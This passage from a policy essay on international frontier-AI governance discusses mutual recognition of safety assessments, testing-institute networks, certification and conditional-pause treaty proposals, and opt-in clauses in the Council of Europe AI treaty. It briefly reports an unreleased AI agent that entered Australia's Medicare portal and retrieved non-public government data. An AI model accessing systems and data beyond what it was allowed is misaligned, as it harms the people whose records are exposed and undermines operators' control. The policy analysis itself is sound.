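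Governments therefore need a way to stop relying on an institute they no longer trust. The Child Abduction Convention has no procedure for withdrawing acceptance of another state's accession, and a party to the 2019 Judgments Convention cannot refuse treaty relations with another state after the deadline for objecting. An AI treaty could let a government stop accepting new assessments from an institute at short notice, and treat existing ones as expired when the developer substantially changes the model.

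### Who would be linked with whom

The Hague conventions show that the default matters when governments do nothing. In an invented example, the EU, the United Kingdom, South Korea, the United States and China join a treaty on recognising assessments. The first four would accept each other's assessments and file any paperwork needed. The United States and China would refuse each other's. The EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea have no settled view of Chinese assessments, and China has none of theirs, so neither side files anything about the other.

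| Default | Linked pairs, out of 10 | China's partners |
|---|---|---|
| No link unless both sides accept | 6 | None |
| Link unless one side objects | 9 | EU, United Kingdom, South Korea |

The default determines the outcome for all three undecided pairs. An acceptance rule would produce a group of American allies, while an objection rule would connect China to most of the others without any of them having chosen that connection.

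If the EU accepts a Chinese assessment and issues its own certificate based on it, the United States might end up accepting the Chinese assessment by recognizing the EU certificate. The treaty could close this loophole by covering only assessments that a party carried out itself. The 2019 convention has a comparable rule for countries with several legal systems, under which a Scottish court need not enforce a foreign judgment merely because an English court has done so.

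For approvals of frontier models, it is probably safer to require a state to accept each partner before their agreement takes effect, since an unwanted partner could approve a dangerous model. A rule that puts the agreement into effect unless a state objects would suit the exchange of raw test results, where an unwanted partner would do little harm.

### What exists

The closest thing to a shared system is the network that ran the 2025 exercise. It began in November 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), the network has published three joint tests, and the second examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages.

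Adan and colleagues coded every member's documented role in the three tests. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and impersonation for the third test, but according to the reports, the lead institute ran them. Canada, a rich country, has no documented model runs either, so money alone does not explain the division of work. The documents do not show whether either country wanted a larger role.

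The United States sat out the third test, and Adan and colleagues found no later test, but the country has stayed in the network. Its testing centre, CAISI, hosted members in San Diego in December 2025 and promised to keep advocating for American interests in the network, according to NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses it. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and concentrated on the science of measurement. In 2026 it finished its first guidance for outside evaluators, which covers how to choose tests, make results comparable and draw out a model's full abilities, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

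The guidance does not require any member to accept another's results. The organisers of the third test also concealed the models' names, so a regulator could not use the results to approve a particular product. The nearest precedent for assessing frontier models came in 2024, when the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Those tests were voluntary and did not replace any legal requirement.

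California's frontier AI law allows a form of recognition, but only for incident reporting. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with standards substantially similar to the state's or stricter, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A developer could then meet the state's reporting duty by following the federal rule. The provision covers only federal rules, so the office could not use it to designate the EU Code of Practice.

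The draft federal bill of June 2026, which the Future of Privacy Forum found close to the state laws, might have been a natural candidate for recognition. But its override of state laws on AI development could leave California with no duty of its own that compliance with a federal rule could satisfy. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal frontier framework yet proposed, but thought the sweeping override made it harmful on balance. Recognition is less drastic than an override because the state law stays in force if the federal rule weakens.

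Article 39 of the EU AI Act allows a limited form of international recognition. An assessment body in a foreign country may do the work of a European one if the EU has an agreement with that country and the body meets the Act's requirements or an equivalent level of compliance. This applies to the Act's "high-risk" systems, such as some used in biometrics and medical devices. It does not cover the separate duties on general-purpose models, which the Commission's AI Office supervises, so an American or British institute cannot use it to clear a frontier model for the European market.

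### Certifying whole jurisdictions

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed a more ambitious scheme about two months before the Bletchley summit. An International AI Organization would certify states instead of companies or models. It would work as follows:

- The organisation would set minimum standards for national AI regulators.
- It would check whether each state had adopted the standards and could enforce them.
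- Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified states, and could also stop exporting advanced chips to them.

A state might also have to write these trade restrictions into its own law before it could receive a certificate. Enforcement usually fails because each government waits for another to take on the burden of punishing a violator. Under this rule, punishment would be automatic unless governments acted together to stop it.

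The suggested standards included licences for training models with more than 10^24 operations (a tenth of the EU's present threshold), for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. National regulators would deal with the companies, so the international staff would see fewer trade secrets. The organisation could monitor companies directly for states that asked it to.

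Under certification, unlike the Hague methods of choosing partners, a central body decides which states qualify. A government would not have to offend another by objecting to it, but it would have to accept every state that the body certified. Trager and colleagues noted that the United States avoids this problem in aviation by running its own checks on other countries' regulators alongside those of the International Civil Aviation Organization. They also warned that foreign checks on AI companies would be controversial and could make the international certificate less valuable.

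The report's evidence that such systems work comes from other industries. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain part of that improvement. The share of countries complying with international standards against money laundering rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. This figure measures whether countries adopted the rules, and the report concedes that the effect on money laundering is hard to assess.

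The proposal recommended that a global summit agree on milestones for the new system and that governments settle its structure within six months. The Bletchley summit instead produced a declaration that imposed no duties, and the organisation does not exist. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, revived the idea with access to advanced chips as the main incentive. An international agency would certify national rules for frontier AI, and states without a certificate could not import them. Belfield hoped the agency would grow out of the network of institutes, but the network has moved towards measurement and away from enforcement.

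### A treaty that pauses training only after a bad result

The 2025 proposal by Scholefield and colleagues for a conditional AI safety treaty would give those institutes much more power. The treaty would require audits of any model trained above a computing threshold rather than ban large models in advance, and states would have to pause a model's development if the institutes found an unacceptable risk.

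The institutes would set and revise the threshold, which earlier proposals put anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. Public testers would examine a model at intervals during training, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private firms would audit the developer's security and management. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computing they used, and inspectors could track chip sales and visit data centres.

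Scholefield and colleagues say that the institutes would probably have to recognise each other's results. This would be difficult when they disagreed. If an American institute examined an American model and found the risk acceptable, a British institute without the same access could not easily show otherwise. If Britain had to recognise the result, it would be bound by an assessment it distrusted, but if it could reject the result, it could demand a pause that the United States would ignore. A panel of testers from several states could help, but the developer's government would have to let foreign officials examine the model.

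Scholefield and colleagues would ideally like military models to be covered as well. This would depart from current practice, because defence exemptions recur across the national AI rules compared in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), and military rules are often unpublished.

### Retaliation that harms the wrong people

Reciprocity is fairly well targeted when it applies to court judgments. If Uruguayan courts stopped enforcing Dutch judgments and Dutch courts stopped enforcing Uruguayan ones in response, the Dutch response would mainly harm people who had won cases in Uruguay. Dropping an AI safety duty in retaliation would put a much wider group of people at risk.

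Suppose ten states each impose a safety duty on their own companies. Each duty costs the state that imposes it 5 and reduces risk by an amount worth 2 to each of the ten states. If all ten keep the duty, each gets 10 × 2 − 5 = 15. The table shows what happens if one state drops its duty and two others then drop theirs to punish it. The numbers are invented.

| | All ten keep the duty | One drops it | Two more retaliate |
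|---|---|---|---|
| State that dropped it first | 15 | 18 | 14 |
| The two retaliating states | 15 | 13 | 14 |
| The other seven states | 15 | 13 | 9 |

The punishment works, since the first state ends up with 14 instead of 15. If only one state had retaliated, the first state would still have had 16. But the seven states that kept their promises lose the most. The two retaliating states also do better than before they retaliated, so it is hard to tell whether they are punishing a violation or joining it.

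Refusing to recognise assessments is a better response. If Britain stopped accepting another state's test results, it would test that state's models itself, and no safety duty would lapse. The other state's developers would face extra work and delay, which is a weak penalty for a company with billions in sales. This would also work only if Britain could get enough access to the models to run the tests.

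Withholding market access is a stronger response. Trager and colleagues proposed that a state could keep its own safety rules and bar models from a country that has abandoned them. The violator's companies would lose sales, but local businesses that depend on the models would too.

This works poorly for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because copies stay in circulation and the developer may earn little from the banned market. Trager and colleagues acknowledged that software is harder to control than physical goods. Their import ban would also be hard to apply to a product designed using a foreign model, since the finished product may show no trace of the model.

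The threat is also weakest against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The United States has a huge domestic market and many of the leading developers, so a state that barred American models would deprive its own firms of some of the best tools. China also has a large market, and Washington already restricts its access to advanced chips, so threatening to withhold them would have little force unless Washington first offered to relax those controls. The prospect of losing market access can put real pressure on smaller states, but Scholefield and colleagues consider their treaty effective only if the United States and China both join.

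## Opt-ins and opt-outs in AI agreements

Making a treaty's hardest parts optional can bring in reluctant states. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, did this in the first binding international treaty on AI. The treaty is a framework convention, meaning it sets broad principles and leaves the details to national law or later agreements. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and has no special rules for the most capable models.

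### A choice that every party must declare

Article 3 of the Council of Europe's AI treaty (2024) requires each party to apply the treaty's rules to AI used by its public authorities and by companies acting for them. Each party must also "address risks and impacts" from other companies' AI. When it signs or ratifies, it must declare whether it will do this by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to those companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It can change its declaration at any time.

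Suppose a private bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan. Norway has declared that it applies the treaty's obligations to companies, so it should make sure that people whose rights the system seriously affects can learn enough to contest a decision and can complain to an authority. Ukraine has chosen other measures instead and might rely on guidance for banks. The Council of Europe's (2024) explanatory report on the treaty allows even voluntary measures.

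Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, finds the two options hard to tell apart because both give parties wide discretion. The choice still affects how easily others can criticise a party, since Norway has accepted a list of specific duties and Ukraine has accepted a general aim.

Parties do not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, and they need no declaration to use this exemption, although these activities must still comply with international law. National defence is outside the treaty. The treaty covers ordinary police work, as well as systems with both security and civilian uses when a party uses them for civilian purposes.

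The treaty also leaves out research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This matters for frontier AI because developers use their strongest models internally first. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the treaty would cover the OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal. OpenAI had not released the agent, but it retrieved non-public data from a government system.

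### Who wanted the options

The drafts of 2022 and early 2023 covered both public bodies and companies. Stoyanova shows that the July 2023 draft dropped the direct rules for companies. The states' positions are still confidential, so accounts of who wanted what rely on leaks and interviews. Hoxtell (2025) gives the fullest account, in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, and interviewed seven people, most of them involved in the talks.

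The United States took part as an observer without a vote, but it and the European Commission dominated the negotiations. American officials could accept binding rules only for government use of AI, because the Biden administration could direct federal agencies and their contractors but Congress had not given it similar power over other companies. The United States therefore wanted the rules to cover other companies only in countries that opted in, while the Commission wanted them covered unless a country opted out.

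Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the American position. According to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*, the United States, Israel and these three countries threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to companies.

Either design would have let the United States exclude its companies, but an opt-out would have required it to exempt them publicly from a human rights treaty. Hoxtell thinks the final text spared it that embarrassment.

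The Commission also proposed an opt-out with a time limit, but the proposal failed, according to National Law Review's *Heavyweight Fight, Did the US or EU KO the AI Treaty?* (2024). Germany, France and six other EU members cared more about attracting signatories than about a strict text. They could accept a looser treaty because the AI Act would bind companies in the EU whatever the treaty required. The Commission did secure a rule that each party must declare its choice.

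Hoxtell calls the result an opt-in, while The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us about global AI* describes the "other measures" route as an opt-out. Neither label fits well, because there is no real default and a government that ratifies has to pick one of the two options.

The two sides switched roles on national security. American officials wanted the treaty to cover it, partly so that governments with poor human rights records, such as China's, could not join without accepting limits on their security services. EU governments had insisted on excluding national security from the AI Act and had not authorised the Commission to negotiate on it, and the United States gave way.

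### One ratification in two years

The Dutch Treaty Database lists 21 signatories to the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights: 15 Council of Europe members, the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. China did not take part in the talks and has not signed.

The treaty is not in force because only the EU has ratified it, on 15 May 2026. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts only towards the five. If the other four ratifications came in December 2026, the treaty could not take effect before 1 April 2027.

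Three signatories have declared how they will treat companies. Norway and the EU will apply the treaty's obligations to them, the EU through the AI Act, and Ukraine will take other measures. The other 18 signatories do not have to declare their approach until they ratify.

None of the five governments that reportedly threatened not to sign has ratified, and Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely under President Trump. The EU, which lost the argument about companies, is the only party to the treaty. So far the concession has secured only signatures, which don't bind anyone to the treaty's rules. Two years is a short time to judge by, though, and the 2005 Choice of Court Convention also started slowly.

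### Signing one chapter of the EU Code

AI companies could choose whether to sign the EU's Code of Practice when it opened in the summer of 2025. The Code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright and safety. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the rest as harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act.

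The Act still applied to both companies, so Meta had to show in some other way that it met all its duties, and xAI had to do the same for transparency and copyright. The Commission warned that companies outside the Code could expect more requests for information. Because the Commission could not issue fines in the first year, refusing mostly meant extra work and a less comfortable relationship with the regulator. Signing has mattered more since then, because the Commission can take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

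The option was fairly safe because it concerned how a company proves compliance, while the Council of Europe's option affects which duties a state takes on.

### What the Hague options suggest

Comparing AI agreements with the Hague treaties is an inference. Most parties to the Service and Evidence Conventions have made declarations about the opt-outs for service by post and pre-trial documents, and both treaties still spread. By contrast, only Switzerland has used the 2005 convention's opt-in for non-exclusive clauses.

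This suggests that drafters should make a difficult duty apply by default and let states refuse it. To refuse, a government has to make a decision and state it publicly, and it can narrow the refusal later, as Germany did in 2022 with its refusal of pre-trial requests. But Germany did so 52 years after the treaty was concluded, which is far too slow for AI.

Defaults have limits, though, since most parties to the Evidence Convention made the effort to opt out of one. The Swiss declaration has no effect until another state makes one too, which explains much of the opt-in's failure. By contrast, a state can opt in to regulating its own AI companies without waiting for a partner. Norway did so on the day it signed, but it gave up little, since it belongs to the European single market and expects to apply the AI Act anyway.

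The biggest difference is whether an alternative remains after a country opts out. Germany refuses service by post under the Hague Service Convention, but litigants can still send papers through its Central Authority. An AI treaty would have no other way to cover American companies if the United States left them out, and private companies build nearly all of the leading models.

Exclusions from the 2005 convention are reciprocal, but a state that chooses "other measures" for its AI companies under the AI treaty loses nothing in return.

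### Can a weak treaty become stronger?

Supporters of optional parts argue that states will join first and accept more later. According to the explanatory report, parties that do not apply the full obligations to companies are expected to develop their approach over time. Each party must report on its measures within two years of joining, and a conference of the parties will review the effects of the declarations. A government can change its declaration alone, whereas an amendment needs every party's consent. But a government can also use a new declaration to weaken its commitment.

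The Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly, PACE, called the separate treatment of companies "a significant loophole" and urged member states to apply the treaty to them in full. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* reported that Nick Reiners of the consultancy Eurasia Group thought the option made the treaty less binding than its signatories claimed. Their objection is stronger for frontier AI than for most other uses. A treaty limited to the public sector still has some effect when governments use AI to award benefits or police streets, but it does little about a company that trains a dangerous model.

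States can also add depth through protocols, which are separate treaties attached to a framework. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas (2024) proposed a framework convention on AI, with more specific rules to follow in protocols. States could then agree on principles and institutions before settling the technical questions. The preamble to the Council of Europe's AI treaty leaves room for "further instruments" on specific issues, so the treaty could in principle serve as the framework. However, its exclusion of defence would limit what a protocol could cover.

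Environmental treaties that began with few obligations and added limits later have had mixed results. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer required very little, but the Montreal Protocol added limits on chemicals two years later, and every UN member has joined the protocol. The 1992 climate convention led to the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which took effect only in 2005 and which the United States signed but never ratified. Companies could develop substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals at a moderate cost, while limits on fossil fuels threatened whole economies. Limits on AI training probably resemble the climate case more closely, because governments expect large economic and military gains from the technology.

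### A core and two optional parts

Suppose 40 states agree a treaty on frontier AI. Only five of them host developers of the most capable models. State A accounts for 60% of the world's frontier training, B for 30%, C for 5%, D for 3% and E for 2%. The treaty has a core and two optional parts:

- **Core, binding on every party.** Each state requires its developers to assess severe risks, protect model weights from theft and report serious incidents. It must also warn any other state that an incident affects.
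- **Test results, binding unless a state refuses.** Parties share the results of their safety tests.
- **Pre-release checks, binding only if a state chooses them.** Foreign testers may examine a model before release, and the state must delay the release if they find a severe risk.

State B and four states without developers refuse to share test results. States C and D, along with 20 states without developers, choose the pre-release checks.

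| | Parties bound | Share of parties | Share of frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 40 | 100% | 100% |
| Test results | 35 | 88% | 70% |
| Pre-release checks | 22 | 55% | 8% |

More than half of the parties accept the checks, yet 92% of frontier training escapes them. A count of ratifications would hide this.

Defaults mainly influence governments that don't care much either way. Making the checks apply unless a state opts out would probably bring in more of the 15 undecided states without developers, because filing a refusal takes effort. It would have little effect on A and B, which have enough at stake to file a refusal on the first day.

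The checks could instead take effect only once states with, say, 55% of frontier training had accepted them. The Kyoto Protocol had a similar rule based on industrialised countries' emissions. The threshold would save C and D from accepting delays that their larger rivals avoid. But the four states other than A have only 40% of the training between them, so A would have a veto.

### Duties that should not be optional

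A duty can safely be optional if the cost of refusing falls mainly on the state that refuses and those who deal with it. Recognising foreign safety assessments meets this test. A state that refuses has to run its own tests, and other states lose little. Three duties in the core fail it:

- **Warning other states.** The state that knows about an incident is often not the one that suffers. If the developer's home state could opt out, the victims would learn nothing at the moment they most need to know.
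- **Protecting model weights.** A thief needs only one copy, so one state with poor security can undo the precautions of the other 39.
- **Covering private companies and internal models.** Without both, the remaining duties would miss most of the developers, and incidents like the Medicare breach.

National security is harder, because States A and B would almost certainly insist on an exception for classified work. The treaty could let them withhold what a model was doing but still require them to warn that it had entered another state's system. Governments hide their own cyber operations, so this duty would be realistic only for accidents, and other states would have trouble telling accidents from deliberate operations.

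Pre-release checks also fail the test, because a dangerous model released in A can harm people everywhere. By that reasoning they belong in the core. But if putting them there kept A and B out of the treaty, even the duty to warn other states would cover only 10% of frontier training.
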